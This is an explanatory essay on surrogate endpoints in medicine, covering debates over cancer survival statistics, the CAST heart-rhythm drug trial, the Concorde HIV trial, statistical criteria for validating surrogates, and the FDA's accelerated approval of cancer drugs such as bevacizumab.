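Bailar and Smith settled on age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined, because it measures death directly, depends less on how doctors diagnose, and prevents anyone from picking only the cancers with favorable trends. This rate had risen 8 percent since 1950. Some colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer, which smoking had made far more common, and doing so would have turned the rise into a 13 percent fall. Bailar and Smith replied that deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had dropped for reasons largely unrelated to treatment, and that leaving those out too reduced the fall to less than 1 percent.

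Critics objected that many of the people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated a decade earlier, before some of the newer drugs were in use, and that mortality had fallen markedly in every age group under 50. Both objections were reasonable, and overall mortality did peak in 1991, only five years after the article. But falling tobacco use was a major reason for the later decline, and Bailar and Smith had called for shifting research from treatment to prevention. They were also right to doubt the National Cancer Institute's target of halving mortality by 2000. Mortality in 2000 was still 0.4 percent above its 1950 level, according to the table *Summary of Changes in Cancer Incidence and Mortality, 1950-2000*.

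Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, compared changes in five-year survival, mortality and incidence for the 20 most common types of solid tumor between 1950 and 1995. Survival rose for all 20, by between 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer and 50 for prostate cancer. Mortality fell for 12 and rose for 8. If better treatment explained the survival gains, the tumors with the largest gains should tend to show the largest falls in mortality, giving a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was 0.00. Changes in survival had a correlation of +0.49 with changes in incidence, as one would expect if doctors were finding more early and harmless tumors.

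Welch and colleagues accepted five-year survival as a valid way to compare treatments within a randomized trial, where survival is measured from the same point in both groups. They objected to using it for comparisons over time, and concluded that the long rise in survival mainly reflected changes in diagnosis.

### Bringing incidence into the calculation

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, a reexamination that borrows Welch's title, argued that a simple correlation between survival and mortality was the wrong test. Few people die of cancer without a diagnosis, so roughly

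mortality ≈ incidence × (1 − survival)

A cancer that becomes more common can kill more people even while each patient's chances improve. The cancers with the largest survival gains also tended to have the largest increases in incidence, so the two effects could cancel out and leave zero correlation between survival gains and changes in mortality. After controlling for the growth in incidence, Lichtenberg found that survival gains were correlated with falls in mortality across 24 cancer types in the United States and 20 in Australia, and estimated that these gains had lowered mortality by about 15 percent in each country.

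This is a good objection to Welch's method, but the equation also holds for overdiagnosis. In the earlier example, diagnoses triple from 1,000 to 3,000 while the share of patients who die falls from 56 percent to about 19 percent, which gives 560 deaths in both cases. If every survival gain came from overdiagnosis, survival would still predict mortality almost perfectly in an analysis that controlled for incidence. Lichtenberg's result is better evidence against lead time as the whole explanation. Finding the same tumors earlier raises incidence only temporarily, so survival gains from lead time alone would have no consistent relationship with mortality.

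The American estimate also depends heavily on prostate cancer. In Lichtenberg's data, relative survival for prostate cancer rose from 68.9 to 99.9 percent, so the share of patients not surviving appears to have dropped about 300-fold. Because the analysis uses proportional changes, prostate cancer accounts for about four fifths of the average improvement behind the 15 percent figure. This reliance is a problem because screening overdiagnoses so much prostate cancer. The Australian estimate depends on it much less.

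Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, divided mortality by incidence to get a rough measure of how deadly each cancer is once diagnosed. By this measure, non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, became less deadly in the United States between 1975 and 2000, even though mortality rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000. Incidence rose faster, from 11 to 20 per 100,000, and at the 1975 ratio mortality would have reached 10.2. Across American cancer types, larger gains in five-year survival tended to accompany larger falls in this ratio, with a correlation of −0.55. The same pattern appeared in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

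Maruvka and colleagues acknowledged that overdiagnosis alone could produce this pattern, since it raises both survival and incidence. They therefore repeated the American analysis on 35 cancer types whose incidence had not increased. They found the same relationship, although for women it was statistically significant only when they allowed at least three years between diagnosis and death. This is probably the best evidence in the debate that many survival gains are real. It isn't conclusive even for those 35 types, because steady incidence can hide overdiagnosis if the dangerous form of a disease is becoming rarer. Maruvka and colleagues also inferred that gains were likely to be real for the cancers they had left out, because they saw no reason to expect much more overdiagnosis there. But rising incidence is one of the main signs of overdiagnosis, so this inference seems too generous.

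Cho and colleagues (2014) took the more practical approach of interpreting survival, incidence and mortality together for each cancer. Lichtenberg's American data, which run from the mid-1970s or 1980 to the early 2000s, illustrate the main patterns.

| Cancer | Five-year relative survival | New diagnoses per 100,000 | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon and rectum | 51% → 67% | 61.4 → 52.7 | 28.1 → 17.1 |
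| Chronic myeloid leukemia | 24% → 53% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 0.3 |
| Melanoma | 82% → 93% | 8.2 → 19.1 | 2.3 → 2.7 |
| Kidney | 51% → 69% | 8.0 → 12.8 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Thyroid | 93% → 97% | 4.8 → 9.1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Cervix | 70% → 72% | 14.3 → 7.4 | 4.5 → 2.4 |

All three measures improved for colorectal cancer, and Cho and colleagues attribute this to better treatment and to early detection that removes growths before they become cancerous. In chronic myeloid leukemia, deaths fell by more than two thirds while diagnoses changed little, which suggests that treatment caused the decline. According to the American Cancer Society's *People Are Now Living Longer After a Cancer Diagnosis*, drugs such as imatinib have given most patients with some types of leukemia a near-normal life expectancy. For melanoma, kidney cancer and thyroid cancer, survival improved and diagnoses rose steeply, but deaths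 hardly changed. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overdiagnosis.

For cervical cancer, by contrast, deaths fell by almost half while five-year survival barely changed. Screening prevents many cervical cancers by finding growths that doctors can remove before they turn malignant. Survival rates include only people diagnosed with cancer, so they don't capture this benefit.

Cho and colleagues conclude that higher survival represents progress only when incidence, mortality or both also fall. This is a sensible test of whether cancer is doing less harm to the population, but it is too strict as a test of treatment. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma would fail it because incidence and mortality both rose, even if doctors had become much better at treating the disease.

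Welch's main point still holds, because all of these replies need data on incidence and deaths to show that higher survival reflects progress. The stronger claim, that changes in diagnosis explain most of the rise in survival, is less certain. A correlation of 0.49 means that changes in incidence account for only about a quarter of the variation in survival gains between tumors, and Lichtenberg showed how a zero correlation with mortality could hide real improvements.

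### The 2026 figures

Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined was 49 percent for Americans diagnosed in the mid-1970s, 63 percent in the mid-1990s and 70 percent in 2015–2021. Rebecca Siegel, the lead author of *Cancer statistics, 2026*, called this a "stunning victory" in the press release and attributed it largely to research that had improved treatment. Age-adjusted mortality fell 34 percent from its peak in 1991 to 2023. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* describes mortality as the best measure of progress because changes in detection affect it less, although the press release's headline was about survival.

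The fall in mortality is strong evidence that Americans are less likely to die of cancer at a given age than they were in 1991, but it doesn't show how much treatment contributed. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the decline averted 4.8 million deaths, by comparing the deaths recorded each year with the number expected if death rates at each age had stayed at their peak. Smoking contributed heavily to that peak. It causes about 87 percent of lung cancers in American men, and the share of Americans who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. The lung cancer death rate among men has fallen 62 percent since 1990. The 4.8 million therefore includes people who avoided lung cancer by never smoking as well as people whom doctors cured. But the decline in smoking can't explain the whole fall in mortality, because the death rate from breast cancer has fallen 44 percent since 1989,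 which the American Cancer Society attributes to treatment and earlier diagnosis.

The 70 percent figure is weak evidence of progress by itself, but the gain among patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body is more persuasive. Their survival doubled, from 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent. Overdiagnosis probably explains little of this gain, because harmless tumors seldom spread that far. Stage migration could explain some of it, because better scans would move patients with small, newly visible tumors into the distant group. Stage migration would also raise survival among patients whose cancer had spread only nearby, which did rise, from 54 to 69 percent.

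Survival and mortality have also improved at different times. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2018* puts five-year survival among white Americans at 35 percent in the early 1950s and 69.7 percent in 2011–2017. Most of that rise had happened by the 1990s, when survival was about 64 percent. Mortality in the same group was no lower in 2000 than in 1950, but by 2018 it was 23.5 percent lower.

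The most striking case is prostate cancer, where five-year survival rose from 68 to 97 percent between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while the death rate rose to a peak in 1993. Since then survival has gained only one point, because it had almost no room left to rise, and the death rate has fallen 53 percent. The American Cancer Society partly credits PSA testing for that fall, so some of the earlier diagnoses that inflated survival may also have saved lives years later. But anyone judging by survival alone would conclude that nearly all the progress came before deaths began to fall.

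## Heart-rhythm drugs and HIV treatment: how medicine learned to test its surrogates

National cancer figures mix the effects of better treatment and earlier diagnosis, and statisticians have to separate them afterward. A randomized trial avoids much of that difficulty because chance decides who gets the treatment. Researchers can then check directly whether a drug that improves a marker also improves the outcome. Two such checks, one on drugs that steady the heartbeat and one on early treatment for HIV, shaped how medicine now tests surrogates.

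### Suppressing extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Doctors feared these beats because they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the circulation (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) reports that the beats were associated with an almost fourfold rise in cardiac deaths. The FDA approved the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine because they suppressed the extra beats well. Since the beats were linked to sudden death, it seemed to follow that suppressing them would save lives.

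The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Every patient first tried the drugs while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits, and only those patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. This selection favored the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they hadn't suppressed.

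The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the final death count for both drugs, after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
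| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3 percent compared with 3.5 percent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs did what the FDA had approved them to do but also increased deaths, which makes this a harmful case of causal bypass.

Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so there were no nonfatal warning signs of the excess deaths. These deaths were apparent only in the comparison with placebo, because a doctor would have seen the extra beats disappear and would have had good reason to blame a sudden death on the patient's original heart disease.

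The 1991 report called the mechanism unknown. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, were especially surprised by the result because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. In hindsight, that made the drugs a poor choice, since they could prevent few deaths but could harm everyone who took them.

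### CD4 counts and viral load

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system. As their number in the blood falls, other infections take hold, and doctors use the count to judge how far the disease has advanced. Zidovudine, an early HIV drug, blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. In its first placebo-controlled trial, it reduced deaths among people with advanced disease over about four months, so doctors hoped that starting it earlier would do more good.

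The *Concorde* trial tested that hope on 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half started zidovudine immediately. The others took a placebo and could start the drug when they fell ill or, after a rule change, when their CD4 count stayed low. Before any serious illness, the immediate group was on zidovudine 81 percent of the time and the deferred group 16 percent.

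After three months, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells per microliter in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. The gap of about 30 cells lasted for at least three years. Yet three-year survival was 92 percent with immediate treatment and 94 percent with deferred treatment, and 18 percent of each group had developed AIDS or died. There were 96 deaths in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group, but chance could explain the difference, and some of the deaths were from overdoses and accidents.

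The immediate group also took significantly longer to reach low CD4 counts, such as 350 or 200. The Concorde researchers warned that if they had treated those thresholds as the main result, they might have stopped the trial early and declared a success. They suggested that zidovudine might have moved poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, or that the rise in CD4 count was too small and brief to matter. They still considered the count's value for predicting the course of a patient's disease "beyond dispute".

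Two earlier American trials, which followed patients for about a year, had reported that zidovudine delayed illness. Concorde's data were consistent with this over a similar period. Among patients who met similar entry rules, 24 of 505 in the immediate group had become seriously ill or died in the first 55 weeks, compared with 37 of 509 in the deferred group. The apparent advantage later disappeared, so illness in the first year was a misleading surrogate too, although it was a real clinical outcome.

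Attention then shifted to viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. In July 1997 the FDA asked its committee of outside advisers whether changes in viral load could support full approval of a drug. Full approval had until then required evidence on illness and death. Seachrist reported that the committee unanimously agreed that they could, although clinical trials had yet to firmly establish the marker. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the committee accepted a fall of about two thirds (0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) as a sign that a drug was acting on the virus.

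Several kinds of evidence supported the change. *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint* (Murray, Elashoff and colleagues, 1999) used data from many drug trials to examine how the size, lowest point and duration of the fall in viral load related to later illness. Drug combinations also suppressed the virus far more strongly than zidovudine alone could, and HIV-related illness had declined since doctors began using them. The FDA later explained that, because of this success, requiring illness and death data for every full approval was neither necessary nor feasible. The decline in illness was evidence about the target outcome itself, although it did not come from a randomized comparison.

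The causal argument for viral load is also strong. The virus copies itself, the infection destroys CD4 cells, and the loss of those cells lets other infections in. Drugs such as zidovudine block the copying, so viral load measures the step that the drugs act on and that leads to the damage. A CD4 count is closer to the illness, but it measures how many cells are in the blood, not how well they work. Neither marker measures a drug's toxicity.

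### Prentice's criteria

Four months before the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under his definition, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues list four working conditions. *Z* stands for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate, *T* for the true outcome, and P(*T* | *S*) for the distribution of true outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value.

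1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(*T* | *Z*) ≠ P(*T*).
3. The surrogate and the outcome go together: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Extra heartbeats met condition 3, which requires only an association, but failed condition 4. If a patient's risk had depended only on the number of extra beats, with fewer being safer, the patients on drugs in CAST would have died less often than those on placebo.

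Condition 4 is hard to establish even when it is true. Researchers need a trial that measured both surrogate and outcome, and by then they already know whether that treatment works. They also have to show that no effect remains, and a small trial can easily miss one. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = (*β* − *β*ₛ) ÷ *β*

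Here *β* is the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, and *β*ₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If a drug adds ten months of life and two months remain after the adjustment, the surrogate explains 80 percent of the effect. Molenberghs and colleagues note that this estimate is unstable when the whole effect is small and tends to have a wide margin of error. Even an estimate of 100 percent can mislead, because a benefit and a harm that the surrogate doesn't capture may have canceled out.

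Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met the standard. He pointed to a large heart disease trial that had reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths.

### Where the marker sits in the causal chain

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed four ways a surrogate can fail. Fleming later explained them at a forum recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

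In one diagram, the disease affects both the marker and the outcome, but the marker does not affect the outcome. Pregnant women with higher CD4 counts are much less likely to pass HIV to their babies. Fleming said that raising the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, nevertheless has no effect on transmission. (Whether amyloid plays a similar bystander role in Alzheimer's disease has been a long dispute.)

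A marker can also lie on just one of several paths from disease to outcome. A treatment that acts only on that path will look more effective than it is. For example, an antibiotic might clear dangerous bacteria from a patient's gut but leave those on the skin, which could still cause a bloodstream infection.

The opposite error is to reject a treatment that works because it does not change the marker. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder considered judging it by how well the children's cells killed bacteria, then decided to count serious infections as well. The drug cut these infections by 70 percent but had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so a trial based on the marker alone would have rejected it.

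In the remaining diagram, the marker may lie on the causal path to the outcome, but the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the marker. Fleming placed the CAST drugs in this category.

### The surrogate paradox

Fleming's example of epoetin, a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells, shows how misleading a surrogate can be when a drug also affects patients in other ways. In a trial of patients with kidney failure, researchers compared a standard dose with a high dose meant to bring the hematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, up to normal. Each ten-point rise in hematocrit was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points, which suggested that deaths would fall by at least 25 percent. Instead the death rate was 30 percent higher, probably in part because the drug promoted blood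 clots.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a marker, and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good marker | 20 of 500 die (4%) | 72 of 800 die (9%) |
| Poor marker | 60 of 500 die (12%) | 34 of 200 die (17%) |
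| Everyone | 80 of 1,000 die (8%) | 106 of 1,000 die (10.6%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with a good marker from 50 to 80 percent. In both the drug and placebo groups, patients with a good marker are less likely to die. At the placebo group's death rates, the improvement in the marker would have reduced deaths from 80 to 56. But the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by five percentage points through a separate effect, which causes 50 more deaths and brings the total to 106.

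The paradox doesn't require a side effect. Suppose a drug improves the marker in 60 of 100 patients, but the marker makes no difference to those 60. In 20 others, who will die unless their marker is good, the drug makes it worse. The drug improves the marker on average, and a good marker saves lives on average, but the drug kills 20 people. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the paradox can therefore occur even when the marker causes the outcome and is not just correlated with it.

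*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher marker values must go with better outcomes within each group, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the marker upward, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same marker value. Researchers can check the second condition without waiting for outcomes, but not the third. The invented trial fails the third condition, at 9 percent against 4 percent.

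For a new drug with no outcome data, researchers have to rely partly on judgment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele: whether the treatment might do harm by a route other than the marker, whether something else might explain the link between marker and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the marker in people other than those whose outcome depends on it. Before CAST, many doctors would probably have answered "no" to all three, so the questions' usefulness depends on how well the people answering them understand the biology.

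### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

Data from a single trial can show that patients with better markers do better. This individual-level association helps a doctor tell a patient what to expect. Choosing between drugs requires a trial-level association, in which drugs with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome. The two associations can differ completely, as four invented trials show. Each trial has three patients on placebo and three on a drug, and each entry gives a patient's marker score followed by months of survival.

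| Trial | Placebo | Drug | Effect on marker | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40: 20, 50: 25, 60: 30 | 45: 18, 55: 23, 65: 28 | +5 | −2 months |
| B | 40: 20, 50: 25, 60: 30 | 45: 24, 55: 29, 65: 34 | +5 | +4 months |
| C | 40: 20, 50: 25, 60: 30 | 55: 23, 65: 28, 75: 33 | +15 | +3 months |
| D | 40: 20, 50: 25, 60: 30 | 55: 19, 65: 24, 75: 29 | +15 | −1 month |

Within every group, ten more points on the marker correspond to exactly five more months of life, so the individual-level association is perfect. But the two drugs that raise the marker by 5 points add one month of life on average, and so do the two that raise it by 15, so the trial-level association is zero. This could happen if a patient's general health determines both marker and survival, while each drug changes them through unrelated mechanisms. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates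 usually pass at the individual level but much less often at the trial level.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, extended Prentice's work. One of their measures was the relative effect, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. A single trial gives only one such ratio, which can't show whether the ratio holds for the next drug. Buyse, Molenberghs and others therefore developed a meta-analytic approach, which combines many trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *α*, and on the outcome, *β*. In its simplest form, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two:

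trial-level R² = (covariance of *α* and *β*)² ÷ (variance of *α* × variance of *β*)

An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 means that a straight-line prediction from the surrogate effect is no better than guessing the average effect on the outcome. In the invented trials the covariance is zero, so R² is zero.

Researchers can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit with reasonable confidence, which even a high R² doesn't show. Suppose that in past trials each extra point on a marker came with half a month of extra survival, and that the 95 percent prediction interval for a new trial extends three months either side of the predicted gain. A drug that raises the marker by 4 points should add about two months, but the interval runs from a loss of one month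 to a gain of five. The whole interval lies above zero only if the drug raises the marker by more than 6 points, so the threshold is 6. If no available drug can raise the marker that far, the surrogate is of little practical use.

These methods need a lot of data. Molenberghs and colleagues applied them to five schizophrenia trials, too few for their full model to produce an estimate. When they instead treated each of the 176 investigators' groups of patients as a separate small trial, they got consistently lower R² values than from simpler calculations based on the five trials. The surrogate's apparent quality therefore depended partly on how they divided the data.

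HIV researchers had more trials to draw on. *Human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level and CD4 count* (Babiker, Breckenridge and colleagues, 2000) combined 16 randomized trials with 13,045 participants. A treatment's effect on viral load predicted its effect on AIDS or death, as did its effect on CD4 count. When the researchers analyzed both markers together, only the CD4 effect remained significant. They judged short-term changes in either marker to be imperfect surrogates, because treatments with similar effects on the markers could have different effects on illness.

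This complicates the usual story in which the CD4 count failed as a surrogate and viral load succeeded. Perhaps a gain in the count predicts a benefit only above some threshold, and Concorde's gap of 30 cells fell below it. The Concorde researchers had suggested that drugs with a larger or longer-lasting effect on the count might help patients more.

### Valid for one class of treatment

All 16 of those trials tested drugs of the same class as zidovudine, so they provide little evidence about treatments that raise CD4 counts in some other way. Prentice's definition of a surrogate already included this limit, since it applies only to the treatments being compared. He noted that smoking habits could be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of antismoking education, but would be useless in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer, because the pill could work without anyone smoking less.

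Cholesterol drugs show how risky it can be to assume that a surrogate that works for one class of drug will work for another. Fleming described a review of 50 trials in which early treatments lowered LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, by about 10 percent without improving overall survival. Statins later lowered it by about 30 percent, and patients lived longer. Researchers then tested adding another drug, torcetrapib, to a statin. The combination lowered LDL further and raised HDL, the form linked to lower risk, but more patients died, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

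A participant at the forum asked Fleming whether a marker would be safer if several classes of drugs, working in different ways, all supported it. Fleming agreed that this would help, but said cholesterol had seemed to have exactly that support until torcetrapib. Ideally, he said, researchers would validate each marker separately for each class of drug.

A surrogate's reliability also depends on the kind of patient. Fleming thought that suppressing HIV to undetectable levels for a year was probably a reliable surrogate for preventing AIDS and death in people with CD4 counts below 150. He thought it was much harder to tell whether it was reliable in recently infected people, who might not become ill for years, although a surrogate would be most useful for them.

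A surrogate's failure may be just as specific. CAST enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, at a time when few patients had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with many other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence. Researchers largely excluded those patients from trials after CAST, so there is still too little evidence to say whether flecainide is safe for them.

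## Cancer trials: tumor growth and stage at diagnosis

Cancer researchers also run randomized trials, which avoid the lead-time bias in national survival figures. But waiting for deaths can take many years, so drug trials often track tumor size, and some screening trials count late-stage diagnoses. As with extra heartbeats and CD4 counts, a drug or screening test could improve these measures without saving anyone's life.

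### Response, progression and survival

Overall survival is the time from random assignment to death from any cause, so it reflects deaths from a drug's side effects as well as the deaths the drug prevents. The FDA describes it as the gold standard in *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug companies.

The response rate is the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount, usually 30 percent of their combined diameter. Tumors rarely shrink that much on their own, so even a small trial with no comparison group can show that a drug is active. Progression-free survival is the time from random assignment until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Growth usually means a 20 percent increase in combined diameter or the appearance of a new tumor.

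Doctors judge tumor shrinkage and growth mainly from scans. *Setting the standard* notes that a trial's own doctors and independent reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a patient's cancer has grown. A patient whose tumor has just passed the 20 percent threshold for growth may feel no different.

### How well tumor measures predict survival

Patients whose tumors shrink tend to live longer, but choosing between drugs by tumor measures requires a trial-level correlation, meaning that treatments with larger effects on those measures also have larger effects on survival. Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published estimates of this correlation, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015). They graded 34 as low (0.7 or less), 16 as medium and 15 as high (0.85 or more). A correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49, so in the low group,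 effects on tumor measures explained less than half of the variation in survival effects.

The cutoffs were set by convention, and every analysis left out some relevant trials. Small trials also measure survival effects imprecisely, which can weaken a correlation even when the surrogate is good. Results varied widely by setting. Three of the high correlations came from trials of drugs given after surgery for colorectal cancer, so a surrogate that is unreliable in one setting may still work in another.

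The more recent *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* covers treatments aimed directly at tumors in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. Across 18 trials, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.80. A treatment would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least about 21 percent, the surrogate threshold effect, for that result to reliably predict longer life.

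Regulators have often approved drugs without this kind of evidence. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* looked for studies supporting the surrogates behind 55 American cancer approvals and found no formal analysis for 25 of them.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials. Cancer drugs account for most of these approvals.

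Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumors. The E2100 trial compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, with and without bevacizumab, in women whose breast cancer had spread. The results appear in Pazdur (2010), *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, a memo by the head of the FDA's cancer drug office. Adding bevacizumab raised the response rate from 22 to 49 percent and median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. Its effect on overall survival was unclear, and could plausibly have been anything from a 28 percent lower death rate to a 5 percent higher one.

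The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, partly because they doubted that slower tumor growth was a benefit in itself. The FDA granted accelerated approval two months later, on condition that two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, confirm the effect. The table gives the results of all three trials. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.48 means that women on bevacizumab progressed or died at about half the rate of women not taking it.

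| Trial and chemotherapy | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Added median months without progression |
|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| RIBBON1, taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| RIBBON1, capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 |

The drug slowed tumor growth in every comparison, but by much less than in E2100. Pazdur suggested that the first result had been a "random high". The researchers had stopped E2100 early, after 65 percent of the planned events, when estimates are less stable. Stopping when a result looks unusually good also selects partly for luck, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The FDA had approved the drug because of the size of its effect, which was the finding most likely to shrink in later trials.

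None of the trials showed a statistically significant gain in survival, nor did a fourth trial in women who had already had other chemotherapy. Serious side effects were more common with bevacizumab, which caused the deaths of about 1 percent of patients. The trials didn't collect data on symptoms of progression, so they couldn't show whether slower tumor growth delayed them. Most of the women had few or no symptoms when they enrolled.

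Many patients and their families told the FDA that bevacizumab had helped. Pazdur accepted that some women might benefit, but nobody could identify them in advance, and each patient was also taking chemotherapy that might explain the improvement. The manufacturer, Genentech, contested the withdrawal at a hearing in June 2011, where the advisers voted 6 to 0 against the company, according to ecancer's *FDA revokes Avastin approval for breast cancer patients*. The FDA's commissioner revoked the approval that year. The four trials had not ruled out a small gain in survival, but they had established the harms much better than any benefit.

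### How many accelerated approvals pay off

*Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years, counting each use of a drug separately. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases and had not in 19. The other 7 still had no results.

A later count, in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), considers only survival. Of 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, 27 had lengthened life, 30 had not, and 33 had no clear result by late 2024. Among approvals with a clear result, about half succeeded in each count. Critics sometimes describe such figures as a failure rate of more than half, which treats missing results as failures.

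The missing results are also a problem because the FDA often stops asking for them. Naci and colleagues found that it had converted 51 of the 90 accelerated approvals to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. For the other 26, the agency used a second surrogate result to confirm the first.

Cancer drugs given accelerated approval may not be much less likely to show a survival benefit than those approved by the ordinary route. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* examined 392 American cancer drug approvals of all kinds from 2006 to 2023 and found a survival benefit for 32 percent, close to the 30 percent in Naci's sample.

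### The case for tumor measures

Patients with advanced cancer may die before a survival trial ends. Naci and colleagues estimated how much early access benefited people on Medicare, the American insurance program for those 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received the 90 treatments early and gained some 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the years gained, while more than half of the patients took a drug with no demonstrated survival benefit for their cancer. Medicare spent about $263,000 extra per year of life gained. The figure was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

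So agencies that relied on surrogates approved some very good drugs early, along with many that did little. Requiring survival data would have avoided much of the waste, but the melanoma patients would have had to wait longer for effective drugs.

Survival can also be a poor measure of what a drug does, because patients often receive other treatments after their cancer progresses. In some trials, patients in the comparison group can switch to the new drug at that point. If it works, they live longer too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. PER's *The Waning Relationship Between Progression-Free Survival and Overall Survival* compares two trials in which similar patients had almost identical progression-free survival. Patients in the second trial lived nearly twice as long, which the article attributes to later treatment.

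Even without switching, a survival gain is harder to detect when patients live long after progression. Suppose a drug extends the time before progression from 6 months to 9 and changes nothing afterward. Survival rises from 8 months to 11 if patients live 2 months after progression, and from 30 to 33 if they live 24. Both gains are three months, but by the usual formula for planning trials, researchers would need to observe roughly eleven times as many deaths to detect the second.

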